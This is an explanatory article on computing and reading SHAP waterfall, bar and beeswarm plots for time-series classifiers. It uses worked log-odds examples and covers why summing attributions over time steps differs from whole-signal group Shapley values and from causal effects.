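# Reading SHAP Waterfall and Beeswarm Plots for Time-Series Classifiers, and Why Their Attributions Are Not Causal Effects

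## SHAP values and time-series classifiers

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides one output of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. Each input receives a number, its SHAP value, and these values add up to the difference between that output and an average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, building on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game. Analysts apply SHAP to classifiers whose inputs are sequences of measurements, such as brain recordings, hand movements or bank transactions. They usually add up each signal's SHAP values over time and present the totals in waterfall, bar and beeswarm plots. A long bar in such a plot does not show that the signal caused the outcome itself, though it is easy to read that way.

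### What the classifier takes in and puts out

A time-series classifier assigns a time-ordered sequence of measurements to a class. It might identify which gesture a hand made or whether a thief has taken over a bank account. When several sensors record at once, the input is a matrix with one row per signal and one column per time step. Many authors call a signal a "channel" or "variable". *Univariate Channel Fusion for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2026) includes the example of a magnetic recording of brain activity during a wrist movement, with ten signals and 400 readings of each. That matrix has 4,000 cells, each representing one signal at one time step.

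Inputs can be far larger. In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) assembled a public archive of 133 classification problems, many of them about brain recordings and human movement. Some have more than a thousand signals or tens of thousands of time steps. The classifiers used on such data work in very different ways. A traditional one stretches and aligns pairs of series, then copies the label of the closest known example. ROCKET, a newer one, slides a large number of random filters along the series and passes summary statistics to a linear model. Many recent designs are neural networks. Few classifiers have a coefficient for each cell that an analyst could read off. SHAP in its general form only requires running the classifier on altered inputs and recording the output, so the same procedure works on all of them.

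The output that SHAP explains must be a number, not a bare label. Most classifiers compute a score for each class before they settle on a label, and SHAP divides up that score. The score may be a probability p or the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Log-odds are zero when p is one half and negative when p is smaller. Log-odds of z correspond to a probability of 1/(1+e^(−z)).

The default scale depends on the software. According to the SHAP package's documentation, it is log-odds for a two-class model from XGBoost, a widely used program for building ensembles of decision trees, and probability for a random forest from the scikit-learn library. The scale affects how to read a contribution, because +0.4 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.12 to about 0.17 but a probability of 0.50 to about 0.60. With more than two classes, each class has its own score and its own set of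 SHAP values.

### Background data, coalitions and the value function

Crediting an input means comparing the classifier's output with and without it. Most classifiers cannot accept missing values, so values from background data replace the absent inputs. Background data can be a set of examples or a single reference example.

The analyst chooses the values that stand in for absent features. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) tried a series of zeros and the average of the training series. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) explained a bank-fraud detector and filled each absent feature's row with that feature's average over the training data. For neural networks, the SHAP documentation suggests using 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen examples, since the whole training set would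 take too much computing time.

The base value is the model's average output over the background data. With a single reference example, it is the output for that example. The meaning of a zero reference depends on how the data are coded, so zero may not be neutral. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) give an example in which the same linear model, applied to the same man, assigns his sex a contribution of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1.

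A coalition is a set of inputs kept at their real values while the rest are treated as absent. The value function v(S) is the rule that defines the model's output when only the inputs in coalition S are present. Most SHAP analyses use one of two such rules.

The marginal value function fills absent inputs from the background data regardless of the inputs that are present. To compute it, take one background example, overwrite the cells in S with the values from the case under study, run the classifier, and repeat for every background example. The average of the outputs is v(S). In symbols, with x for the case, r for a background example and f for the classifier:

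v(S) = average over r of f(x inside S, r outside S)

The conditional value function fills absent inputs with values that are likely given the inputs that are present:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X equals x inside S ]

Suppose a patient's heart rate is 150 and their breathing rate is treated as absent. The marginal rule can fill in a breathing rate from anyone in the background data, including someone asleep, whereas the conditional rule should use people whose hearts are also racing. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules agree only when the inputs are independent, which successive readings from one sensor rarely are.

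The conditional rule is much harder to compute. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet. Hardly anyone in a dataset has exactly that height, so there is almost nobody to average over, and matching on several inputs at once makes the shortage worse. Analysts who want conditional values therefore usually fit an extra model to estimate them. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, then approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that inputs are independent, which made the computation feasible. Researchers disagree about which rule is right, because the choice can determine whether an input the classifier ignores receives credit.

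Many authors and the SHAP package call the marginal rule "interventional", and some authors call the conditional rule "observational". Chen and colleagues avoid "interventional" because it could be ambiguous, since the intervention changes the model's input values without changing the things they measure.

### Shapley's formula

Shapley asked how to divide a joint gain among players who contribute unequally and whose contributions depend on who else takes part. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee may add a lot of profit when a certain colleague is present and none when that colleague is absent, so comparing profit with and without the employee for just one group of colleagues doesn't determine what the employee should earn. Shapley's solution was to average over all such comparisons. Shapley (1967)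 later described the result in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

In SHAP the inputs are the players and v is the gain. For d inputs, the SHAP value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The left-hand bracket is a weight, and it has a simple meaning. Suppose the inputs arrive one at a time in random order, with all d! orders equally likely. The weight is the probability that the inputs arriving before i are exactly those in S. So a SHAP value is the average change in the model's output at the moment an input arrives, over all possible orders of arrival.

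Put this way, it is easy to see why the values add up. In any one order the output starts at v(∅), the value when every input is absent, and ends at f(x), the value when all of them are present. The changes along the way must sum to the difference. That holds for every order, so it also holds for the average over orders:

f(x) = v(∅) + φ(1) + φ(2) + … + φ(d)

Since v(∅) is the base value, the SHAP values sum to the output minus the base value. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, but it is more commonly called additivity. This property lets a plot lay the contributions end to end.

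Many other ways of splitting the output would also add up, so Lundberg and Lee's theorem uses two further conditions to single out Shapley's. Missingness requires that an input absent from the case receive zero. Consistency requires that an input's value not fall when the model changes so that the input's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other inputs are present. Only Shapley's split adds up and meets both conditions. However, the theorem takes the value function as given. An analyst who switches from the marginal to the conditional rule, or changes the background set, gets different values, and the theorem applies equally to both sets.

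### A worked example

Two signals, A and B, are read at three time steps each, which makes six cells: a1, a2, a3, b1, b2 and b3. A classifier computes the log-odds of some class as

−2.0 + 1.2·a1·a2·b2 − 0.7·a3

The three-way product makes the classifier respond to a pattern, raising the score only when A is up at steps 1 and 2 and B is up at step 2. In the case under study every cell is 1, and the background data are a single reference case in which every cell is 0. The base value is therefore −2.0 (a probability of about 0.12), and the output is −2.0 + 1.2 − 0.7 = −1.5 (a probability of about 0.18). SHAP divides the difference of +0.5 among the six cells.

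Switching cell a3 from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 0.7 regardless of the other cells' values, so its average change is −0.7. Cells b1 and b3 do not appear in the formula, so they never change the output and their SHAP values are 0.

Adding cell a1 changes the output only if a2 and b2 have both arrived already, in which case the product jumps from 0 to 1 and the output rises by 1.2. If the cells arrive in the order a1, a3, b2, a2, b1, b3, the output stays at −2.0 when a1 arrives, falls to −2.7 with a3, stays there with b2, and rises to −1.5 with a2. In this order, a2 is credited with the whole 1.2, and a1 and b2 with none of it. But each of a1, a2 and b2 is the last of the three to arrive in exactly a third of all orders, so each receives 1.2/3 = +0.4 on average. The formula gives the same value, because eight of the 32 coalitions that lack a1 contain both a2 and b2, and the weights of those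 eight sum to one third.

| SHAP value (log-odds) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| Signal B | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |

The six values sum to +0.5, as additivity requires.

Changing the background data changes the table even when the classifier and the explained case stay the same. Suppose the background also includes a second reference case, identical to the original except that a3 is 1. Its output is −2.7, so the base value becomes the average of −2.0 and −2.7, which is −2.35. Because a3 has the same value in the explained case and the new reference, its contribution relative to that reference is zero. Averaged over both references, its SHAP value shrinks to −0.35. The other SHAP values don't change, and the base value and SHAP values still sum to −1.5.

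### When there are too many coalitions

Six cells form 64 coalitions, few enough to check by hand, but each additional cell doubles the number. Papadeas and colleagues' experiments include a dataset of hand gestures recorded by a three-axis accelerometer over 315 time steps. Each recording is a small input by current standards, yet its 945 cells form about 10^284 coalitions.

Software therefore estimates SHAP values. One method samples random orders in which the inputs arrive and averages each input's effect on the output over those orders. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead runs the classifier on a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression with one on/off variable for each input. They proved that, with the right weights, a regression on all the coalitions has the SHAP values as its coefficients. Both methods sample at random, so two runs can give somewhat different values.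 Some faster algorithms use the structure of a particular kind of model, including an exact one for ensembles of decision trees and an approximate one for neural networks. Grouping inputs also reduces the computation. Papadeas and colleagues treated each block of consecutive time steps as a single input, and Bento and colleagues grouped together old events that had little bearing on the score.

### Two causal questions

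Suppose now that signal A is a hospital patient's heart rate, coded 1 for fast and 0 for normal, and that the classifier estimates the chance that the patient will soon get worse. Cell a3 has a SHAP value of −0.7. A doctor might ask two different questions about it.

One question is how the classifier's output changes when someone alters an input and reruns the model. Anyone with access to the classifier can test this. Setting a3 to 0 and leaving the other cells unchanged raises the log-odds from −1.5 to −0.8 and the probability from 0.18 to 0.31.

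The other question is how the real outcome would change if an action changed the measured quantity. For example, would this patient have been in more danger if a drug had lowered their heart rate at step 3? We can't tell from the classifier's formula. Nurses may have got the patient out of bed by then, which raises the heart rate and happens mostly to patients who are recovering. The classifier could then use the fast heart rate as a sign of recovery, even though slowing the heart would do the patient no harm.

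Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the causes of a model's output from causal relations in the world by giving each feature two variables, one for its true value in the object and one for the number that enters the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but overwriting the number breaks the link, and the output then depends on a value the object never had. The inputs cause the output in this narrow technical sense, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. Those relations may even run from the class to the measurements, as with the accelerometer readings, which are produced by the gesture.

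*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the familiar example of ice cream and drowning. A model trained on the two can predict more drownings when someone raises the ice cream sales figure. This effect on the model is real and measurable, but selling more ice cream does not cause drownings. A marginal SHAP value averages the effects of many such changes to the classifier's inputs.

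## How waterfall, bar and beeswarm plots are drawn and read

The SHAP package has a function for each of the three common plots. A waterfall plot shows, step by step, how the inputs' contributions add up from the base value to the model's output for one case. A bar plot has one bar per input, either for a single case or for an average over many. A beeswarm plot has a row of dots for each input, with one dot per case. All three take one number per input, so they suit an ordinary table of data better than a sequence.

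### A waterfall plot, row by row

The *waterfall plot* page of SHAP's documentation uses an XGBoost model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. The horizontal axis is the model's output. The plot starts from the base value at the bottom, and each row adds one input's SHAP value as a bar that begins where the bar below it ended. Positive values are red bars pointing right, and negative values are blue bars pointing left.

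The software sorts the rows by the size of the SHAP value, ignoring its sign, and puts the largest at the top, so the biggest step comes last when reading from the bottom up. It prints each input's value in this case in grey next to the input's name. Because SHAP values are additive, the top bar ends at the model's output.

The two-signal classifier from the previous section gave log-odds of −1.5 against a base value of −2.0. Its waterfall has six rows, listed here from top to bottom as they would appear in the plot:

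| Cell | Value in grey | Step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a3 | 1 | −0.7 (blue) | −1.5, the output |
| a1 | 1 | +0.4 (red) | −0.8 |
| a2 | 1 | +0.4 (red) | −1.2 |
| b2 | 1 | +0.4 (red) | −1.6 |
| b1 | 1 | 0 | −2.0 |
| b3 | 1 | 0 | −2.0, the base value |

Each running total is the base value plus the SHAP values added so far, not the output the classifier would give for those cells alone. After signal B's three cells, the total is −1.6, but if only those cells were present, the classifier's log-odds would still be −2.0, because b2 has no effect without a1 and a2. Each SHAP value is already an average over all orders in which the cells could be added, so the order of the rows adds no information.

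The rows aren't in time order either. Cell a3 is at the top because it has the largest SHAP value, and it would be there even if it were the first reading instead of the last.

By default a waterfall plot has at most ten rows, though the analyst can raise the limit. The income model has 12 inputs, so nine get their own row and the software merges the three with the smallest contributions into one. The merged row is always at the bottom, however long its bar is. Its bar shows the sum of the merged SHAP values, including their signs, so large positive and negative totals can cancel out, and many tiny contributions of the same sign can add up to the longest bar in the plot.

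Merging can also separate inputs that deserve equal credit. With a limit of four rows, the two-signal plot would name a3 and two of the three cells worth +0.4 each. The third would join b1 and b3 in a merged row, also worth +0.4. A reader would see only two of the pattern's three cells by name and might assume the third is unimportant.

The Python function accepts only one case at a time. In R, shapviz's *SHAP Waterfall Plot* also accepts several cases and averages their SHAP values, so an input that raises the model's output for half the cases and lowers it for the other half can have almost no bar. The plot prints an input's value only if all the cases share it.

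### Log-odds and percentage points

The documentation's income model is shown in log-odds, so a waterfall plot that ends below zero means a predicted probability under one half. A plot whose bars are all red can still end well below zero if the base value is low enough.

A bar's length does not convert to percentage points at a fixed rate, because the same step changes the probability more near one half than near zero. In the two-signal waterfall, three consecutive steps of +0.4 raise the probability by about 5, 6 and 8 points. Those figures depend on how the bars are sorted. If the software drew a3's step of −0.7 first, the same three red bars would start from −2.7 and raise the probability by about 3, 4 and 5 points.

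An analyst who wants contributions in percentage points can apply Shapley's formula to the probability. In the two-signal example, a1, a2 and b2 receive +4.6 points each and a3 receives −7.4. These add up to the 6.3-point difference between the base probability of 11.9% and the output of 18.2%. The contribution of a3 is 1.75 times the size of a1's in log-odds but about 1.6 times in probability. The a3 cell acts independently of the other cells on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale.

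Even on the probability scale, readers can confuse percentage points with percentages. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains a random forest's prediction of heart disease for one patient. The type of chest pain contributed −0.15 and the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram +0.14. All the contributions summed to −0.19, which the paper describes as a risk about 36% lower than the average patient's. Both figures can be right if the average predicted risk is about 0.53, since a fall of 19 percentage points from there is a fall of about 36%.

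### Why one waterfall cannot show what another value would do

One person in the documentation's income example had a capital gain of $2,174, which sharply lowers the predicted chance of a high income. This is surprising because people with investments to sell tend to be better off. A reader who saw only the waterfall plot might conclude that capital gains generally lower the model's prediction, or that a larger gain would have lowered this one further.

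The plot can't settle either point, because it shows only one value of capital gain. The SHAP documentation then uses a scatter plot with a dot for each person, capital gain on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Small capital gains have more negative SHAP values than no gain. The documentation doesn't explain why, but it recommends looking more closely at the data and retraining on resampled data to see how stable the pattern is.

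A second waterfall plot from the same dataset, in Lin and Fukuyama's *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), shows a person with no capital gain. Their model's log-odds for this person were −6.75, a probability of about 0.1%. Capital gain was by far the largest negative contribution here too, even though the person in the first plot had a gain of $2,174. The two plots come from separately trained models, but they need not contradict each other. A SHAP value compares the case with the background data, and a few people with very large gains can raise the average so that everyone else falls below it.

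In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) describe a SHAP value as the height of a curve and note that many users confuse it with the slope. Their example is a model that adds cos(2πx) to a function of a second input, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x = 1/4 the cosine is zero, which is also its average, so the SHAP value of x is zero and a waterfall plot would show no bar for x. But the cosine is steepest there, so a small change in x moves the output more than at almost any other point.

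The two-signal example has a milder version of the same problem. The bar for a1 is 0.4 long, but resetting a1 to 0 and rerunning the classifier lowers the log-odds by 1.2, because the whole three-way product becomes 0.

To see how predictions vary with one input, Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend a partial dependence plot instead. The analyst sets the input to the same value for everyone, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for a range of values. When inputs are correlated, this plot can combine values that never occur together, as the marginal rule can.

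### Bar plots and what averaging removes

SHAP's *bar plot* has two forms, and the software chooses between them based on the data it receives. For a single case, it draws the SHAP values as signed bars from a common zero line. These are the same values a waterfall shows, but without the base value and the output. The bars' lengths are easier to compare than in a waterfall because they all start at zero, but it is harder to see where the prediction ends up.

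Given many cases, the software draws each input's mean absolute SHAP value. For N cases, where φ(i, n) is the SHAP value of input i in case n, the bar's length is

( |φ(i, 1)| + |φ(i, 2)| + … + |φ(i, N)| ) / N

Taking absolute values before averaging stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling. An input that contributes +0.5 in half the cases and −0.5 in the other half gets a bar of 0.5, where a plain average would be zero. However, the bar's length doesn't show whether high values of the input raise the output, lower it, or do both in different cases.

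Splitting the cases into groups recovers some of the detail. The documentation shows separate bars for men and women. It also includes an example that uses a small decision tree to look for the groups whose SHAP values differ most. In the income data, this tree separates people with high capital gains from people with low ones.

Another option draws brackets around redundant inputs, meaning inputs that could replace each other without loss of accuracy. To find them, the software trains a small model on every pair of inputs and estimates how redundant each pair is. In the income data, only marital status and family relationship pass the default threshold. A recording contains a lot of redundancy, but 1,200 cells would need 719,400 models, one for each pair.

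### Beeswarm plots

In SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, each row is an input and each dot in the row is a case. The dot's horizontal position shows the input's SHAP value for that case. Dots with similar SHAP values pile up vertically, so the row is thicker where many cases have similar contributions. The dot's colour shows the input's own value, from blue for low to red for high. By default, the plot has ten rows, sorted by mean absolute SHAP value.

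A global bar therefore summarizes one beeswarm row. Its length is the average position of the row's dots after the negative ones are reflected across zero to the positive side. The documentation shows the reflected dots, all in red, next to the bars.

The averaging in a bar plot can hide large differences between inputs. Suppose one input has a SHAP value of 0.1 in every case, and another has a value of 1.0 in a tenth of the cases and zero in the rest. Both have a mean of 0.1, so their bars are equally long. In the beeswarm plot, the first input appears as a tight cluster close to zero, and the second as a large cluster at zero with a smaller one far to the right. For a classifier that detects rare emergencies, the second input may matter more.

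The default order ranks the two inputs equally, and with hundreds of inputs either could miss the top ten. The documentation suggests ordering by the maximum absolute value to find large effects on individuals. The second input would then count as 1.0 and the first as 0.1. However, a single unusual case or one badly estimated SHAP value can bring an input to the top of this order.

Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that, in medical data, the majority's dots can hide those of a clinically important group with very few patients. Ordering rows by maximum helps bring the right row into the plot but doesn't make a handful of dots easier to notice.

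When dots of one colour lie far apart in an input's row, the input's contribution depends on other inputs. For example, we can give the two-signal classifier a second case in which a2 is 0 and every other cell is 1. Cell a1 is 1 in both cases, so both its dots are red, but its SHAP value is +0.4 in the original case and zero in the new one, where the pattern can't be completed. Padmanabhan and colleagues read the row for age in their heart-disease plot this way. Older patients tended to have higher contributions from age, but by varying amounts, which suggests that age interacts with something else.

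A beeswarm doesn't link each patient's dots across rows, so a reader can't tell whether the patients far to the right for heart rate are also far to the right for breathing rate. SHAP's *heatmap plot* shows each case as a column and each input as a row. Colour gives the SHAP value, and a line above the columns shows the model's output. By default, the software places cases with similar explanations next to each other, which makes it easier to see groups of cases that the model gave the same output for the same reasons.

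### Two meanings of red

Red and blue mean different things in waterfall and beeswarm plots. In a waterfall, red marks a positive contribution. In a beeswarm, red marks a high input value, and the dot's position shows whether its contribution is positive. For example, a red dot left of zero is a high value that lowered the output.

Enouen and Liu object to this colouring. They argue that red and blue suit SHAP values because these can be positive or negative. Using the same colours for the input confuses the two quantities. It also applies a scale meant for positive and negative values to inputs that usually just run from low to high. Padmanabhan and colleagues avoid both problems by colouring their beeswarm from purple to yellow.

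Enouen and Liu's larger complaint applies whatever colours the plot uses. They call the curve of an input's contribution against its value a shape function. A beeswarm row flattens that curve and shows the input's value only by colour, which people judge much less precisely than position. The loss is greatest when the curve rises and falls repeatedly. For example, if a model's output depends on the time of day, midnight and 11 p.m. have similar effects but colours from opposite ends of the scale.

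They prefer to draw the shape functions directly. Failing that, they would remove the colour or replace the dots with one number, the variance of the input's SHAP values. The scatter plot in the SHAP package comes close to a shape function, although its dots form a cloud instead of a line if the input interacts with others. The variance needs some care, because in the example of the tied inputs it is 0.09 for the input with a SHAP value of 1.0 in a tenth of cases, but zero for the input with a SHAP value of 0.1 every time, which would therefore rank last.

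Colour also doesn't show the context of a value. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that a high cholesterol reading can represent good control in a patient on statins but be a bad sign in another patient, and that both dots would be the same colour.

The table gives one sound reading and one misreading of each plot, for a classifier that estimates a hospital patient's chance of getting worse.

| Plot | Sound reading | Misreading |
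|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | "The fast heart rate at step 3 accounts for −0.7 of the gap between this patient's log-odds and the base value." | "Slowing this patient's heart at step 3 would have put them in more danger." |
| Bar, many patients | "Heart rate's contribution had an average size of 0.3 log-odds in these patients." | "A faster heart rate raises the predicted risk." |
| Beeswarm | "In these patients, high heart rates mostly came with positive contributions." | "The red dots are the patients at high risk." |

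### Fitting a sequence into the plots

A beeswarm needs a table with one row per case and one column per input, and a waterfall needs a single row of that table. For sequence data, SHAP's tool for neural networks returns SHAP values in the same shape as the input, so 500 recordings of 20 signals over 60 time steps usually produce a block of 500 × 60 × 20 numbers. If the classifier has four classes, the block gains a last dimension of four. Passing the block directly to the beeswarm function produces an error.

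The dimensions are in the same order as in the input, and some neural networks take the signal dimension before the time dimension. An analyst who sums over the wrong dimension gets one total per time step instead of one per signal, and the software may not report an error.

Old code carries a similar risk. For models with several outputs, SHAP used to return a list with one item per output, but since version 0.45.0 (March 2024) it has returned a single array, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Code that takes item 1 to get the second class now gets the second case.

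The analyst has three ways to reduce the block to one row per case. One is to keep a single time step, often the last. This is simple, but the contributions no longer add up to the prediction. At step 2 of the two-signal example, a2 and b2 contribute +0.4 each, so a waterfall of that step alone would run from −2.0 to −1.2, although the classifier's actual output is −1.5.

Another way is to flatten the block, so that every cell becomes an input with a name such as "heart rate, 5 steps ago". This keeps all the contributions, and they still add up, but there are too many to plot individually. With 20 signals and 60 steps there are 1,200 cells, so a ten-row waterfall shows nine of them separately and merges the other 1,191 into one row.

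Ranking by cell also favours signals with brief effects. A signal that contributes +0.01 at each of 60 steps totals +0.6, but each of its cells ranks below a single +0.1 cell from another signal. In a flattened plot, the first signal could be hidden in the merged row while the second appears near the top. A beeswarm normally ends with a similar row that sums the leftover inputs, though version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, added an option to turn it off.

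*Efficient Deep Learning for Short-Term Solar Irradiance Time Series Forecasting* (Hoang, 2025) includes a flattened beeswarm. Its models forecast sunlight in Ho Chi Minh City an hour ahead rather than classify, but the plot works the same way. Hoang computed SHAP values for 400 daytime cases, using 20 background examples, and ranked the cells by mean absolute SHAP value. For the Mamba model, the top row was the sunlight expected under a clear sky 23 steps earlier. Cloud type at the latest step was also prominent.

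Hoang takes the top row as evidence that Mamba relies on the previous day's pattern. But the row's label counts steps, and the paper is unclear about how long a step is. It describes the input as 24 hours of half-hourly readings, which would be 48 steps, although the labels go back only 23 steps from the latest. If a step is half an hour, the top row refers to 11.5 hours earlier, not the previous day. A flattened plot needs the step length stated next to it.

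Hoang also plotted the importance of the top-ranked inputs against time, which keeps the order of events visible. For Mamba, importance was high at both ends of the window, while a Transformer relied almost entirely on the latest step. In a flattened beeswarm, readers would have to work out this difference from the row labels.

Most analysts choose the remaining option, which is to add up each signal's SHAP values over time. This reduces the 1,200 cells to 20 rows, and a default waterfall shows nine of them individually and merges the other 11. The totals still sum to the difference between the base value and the output. In the two-signal example, the waterfall now has only two steps, +0.1 for A and +0.4 for B, and A's −0.7 is no longer visible.

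Summing a feature's SHAP values over time leaves the software without a single feature value to print in grey on the waterfall plot or use to colour a dot in the beeswarm, because a heart rate over 60 steps is 60 numbers. The analyst can supply a stand-in, such as the average or the latest reading, or leave the values out, in which case SHAP draws the beeswarm without colouring the dots by value. The caption needs to name any stand-in, because a red dot might otherwise suggest that the heart rate was high throughout when it was high only on average or only at the end.

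### More than two classes

A waterfall or beeswarm plot can show SHAP values for only one class at a time, so with several classes the analyst has to choose one class or draw a plot for each.

For two classes on the probability scale, one plot is enough because the two probabilities add up to 1. An input that contributes +3 percentage points to one class therefore contributes −3 to the other. With more classes, each input's contributions still add up to zero across the classes, so a signal that raises the probability of one gesture must lower the probability of at least one other.

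Raw class scores do not balance in this way, so a plot of one class can be misleading. Many classifiers convert the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Suppose a signal contributes +0.5 to the score for "wave" and +1.0 to the score for "point". The waterfall for "wave" shows the signal as a red bar, but the signal raises the score for "point" by 0.5 more, so the odds of "wave" against "point" fall by about 39%. To interpret the red bar, a reader also needs the plot for "point".

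The global bar plot can show all the classes together. For each input, SHAP stacks one segment per class, each as long as the input's mean absolute SHAP value for that class. The total length indicates how much the input affects the scores overall, but global bars don't show whether an input raises or lowers the scores.

Lin and Fukuyama's simulation shows that bar plots can also hide different routes to the same class. They generated 1,500 points with ten inputs and three classes. Points mostly belonged to class 1 if their first two inputs were both positive, class 2 if both were negative, and class 3 if the signs differed, so there were two routes into class 3. Lin and Fukuyama trained a decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network on the data, and the first two inputs ranked highest in all three stacked bar plots. The plots didn't show the two routes because averaging absolute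 SHAP values over the whole dataset mixes them together.

Lin and Fukuyama extended the waterfall plot to several classes to separate the routes. Each input's SHAP values for the three classes form an arrow in three-dimensional space. Laying the arrows end to end, largest first, gives a path from the average output to the prediction, and a standard projection flattens the path onto a page. They grouped the points by their SHAP values and drew an average path for each group. The paths for the two groups in class 3 started in different directions and ended close together. The flattened axes mix the classes, so a reader can follow the path but can't read off how much an input added to the output for any one class.

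## What changes when contributions are summed over time steps

Adding up a signal's SHAP values over time gives its cell sum. Additivity guarantees that the cell sums of all the signals add up to the output minus the base value, but it doesn't determine how that total is divided among them. An analyst can also treat the whole signal as a single input in Shapley's formula, switching all its time steps on or off together. This gives the signal's group value, which can differ from its cell sum in size and even in sign.

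### Two numbers for the same signal

The two-signal classifier's log-odds are −2.0 + 1.2·a1·a2·b2 − 0.7·a3. When every cell is 1, the cells' contributions sum to +0.1 for A and +0.4 for B.

With whole signals as the inputs there are only four coalitions:

| Signals present | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Neither | −2.0 |
| A only | −2.7 |
| B only | −2.0 |
| Both | −1.5 |

If A is added first, the output falls by 0.7, because a3 takes effect while the pattern is still incomplete. If A is added after B, the output rises by 0.5. A's group value is the average, −0.1. B changes nothing when it is added first and raises the output by 1.2 when it is added second, so its group value is +0.6.

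Both pairs of numbers sum to +0.5, so an analyst could draw two correct waterfalls for this case, each running from −2.0 to −1.5, with A's bar red in one and blue in the other. The bars differ because the cell sums average over coalitions that contain only part of a signal, such as a1 and a3 without a2, and the group values exclude those coalitions. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason why adding cell values over time does not recover the values of whole features.

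### How each method divides an interaction

The whole discrepancy comes from the three-way product. The −0.7 belongs to A under either method, but the methods split the +1.2 differently.

An interaction is a part of the output that appears only when several cells are all present. Any value function v can be split into parts w(T), each of which appears only when every cell in the set T is present, so v(S) is the sum of w(T) over every subset T of S. In the example, w is 1.2 for the set {a1, a2, b2}, −0.7 for {a3} alone, and −2.0 for the empty set. Zhao and colleagues use this decomposition to explain each cell's share. The output changes by w(T) when the last cell of T is added, and each cell of T is equally likely to be last, so each receives w(T) divided by the number of cells in T.

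When whole signals arrive, the same interaction takes effect once the last of the signals involved is present. Each of those signals is equally likely to be last. This gives two formulas for a signal's contribution, where both sums run over the sets T that include at least one of its cells:

cell sum = Σ w(T) × (the signal's cells in T) / (all cells in T)

group value = Σ w(T) / (number of signals with a cell in T)

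A has two of the pattern's three cells, so its cell sum includes two thirds of the 1.2, or 0.8. Its group value includes half, or 0.6. Subtracting 0.7 from each gives +0.1 for the cell sum and −0.1 for the group value.

Cell sums and group values agree when an interaction involves cells of only one signal, or the same number of cells from each of two signals. If the pattern needed only a1 and b2, for example, both methods would give −0.1 for A and +0.6 for B. But if a pattern joins 59 readings of one signal to a single reading of another, the first signal gets 59/60 of the credit in the cell sums and half of it in the group values.

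Cell sums therefore depend on how finely the recording divides time. Suppose A's sensor took readings twice as often, and the classifier required all four of A's cells to be up before adding the same 1.2. The product would have five factors instead of three, so A's share would rise from 0.8 to 0.96 and B's would fall from 0.4 to 0.24, although the classifier would be responding to the same stretch of the same signals. The group values would not change.

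Economists defined the group value long before SHAP. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (Kwon, Lee and Pouliot, 2024) traces it to a 1989 paper by Gul and lists four conditions that only this division meets when the players are groups. One of them, symmetry, requires equal credit for two groups that have the same effect in every coalition. The product term alone shows that summing cell values can violate symmetry. Neither A nor B has any effect on this term without the other, so symmetry requires 0.6 each, but the cell sums are 0.8 and 0.4.

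That supports using the group value for questions about whole signals, but reading it safely still requires checking the masked inputs behind it. Zhao and colleagues trained a forecasting model on synthetic data in which two features were noisy copies of one underlying signal. They compared the credit the pair received with the accuracy the model lost when both copies were missing. With cells as players, the credit was 104% of the loss when the copies were most alike. With whole features as players, it averaged 347% of the loss and varied widely between runs.

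They point out that removing a feature's entire history while keeping its near-copy creates an input unlike anything in the data, and the model's response to that input counts towards the group value. Their method divides up forecast error instead of the model's output, so the percentages do not carry over to an ordinary SHAP plot. The masking problem does carry over. For example, a classifier that has never seen a flat heart-rate trace alongside rapid breathing may respond erratically to that combination.

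### The groupShapley theorem

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved in *groupShapley* that the cell sum equals the group value under two conditions. Their proof covers groups of features in general. In a recording, each group consists of one signal's cells.

1. The model is a sum of separate functions, one per signal, so that f(x) = f₁(signal 1) + f₂(signal 2) + … with no term that mixes signals.
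2. The signals are statistically independent of each other.

Under these conditions, both numbers for signal g are equal to

f_g(its values in this case) − the average of f_g

The proof is easiest to follow if cells are added one at a time, in random order. When both conditions hold, v(S) is a sum of one term per signal, and each term depends only on which of that signal's cells are present. Adding a heart-rate cell therefore changes the output by an amount that depends only on which heart-rate cells are already present. The heart-rate cells thus form a separate game, and by additivity their SHAP values sum to the change in output from having none of them to having all of them. Adding the whole heart-rate signal at once changes the output by that same amount, whichever other signals are present, so averaging over orders gives the signal a SHAP value equal to the sum of its cells' values.

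Readings within a signal can interact and correlate to any degree, which matters for time series because consecutive readings usually resemble each other. In one simulation, Jullum and colleagues fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and found only a small gap between the two methods when correlation between groups was low.

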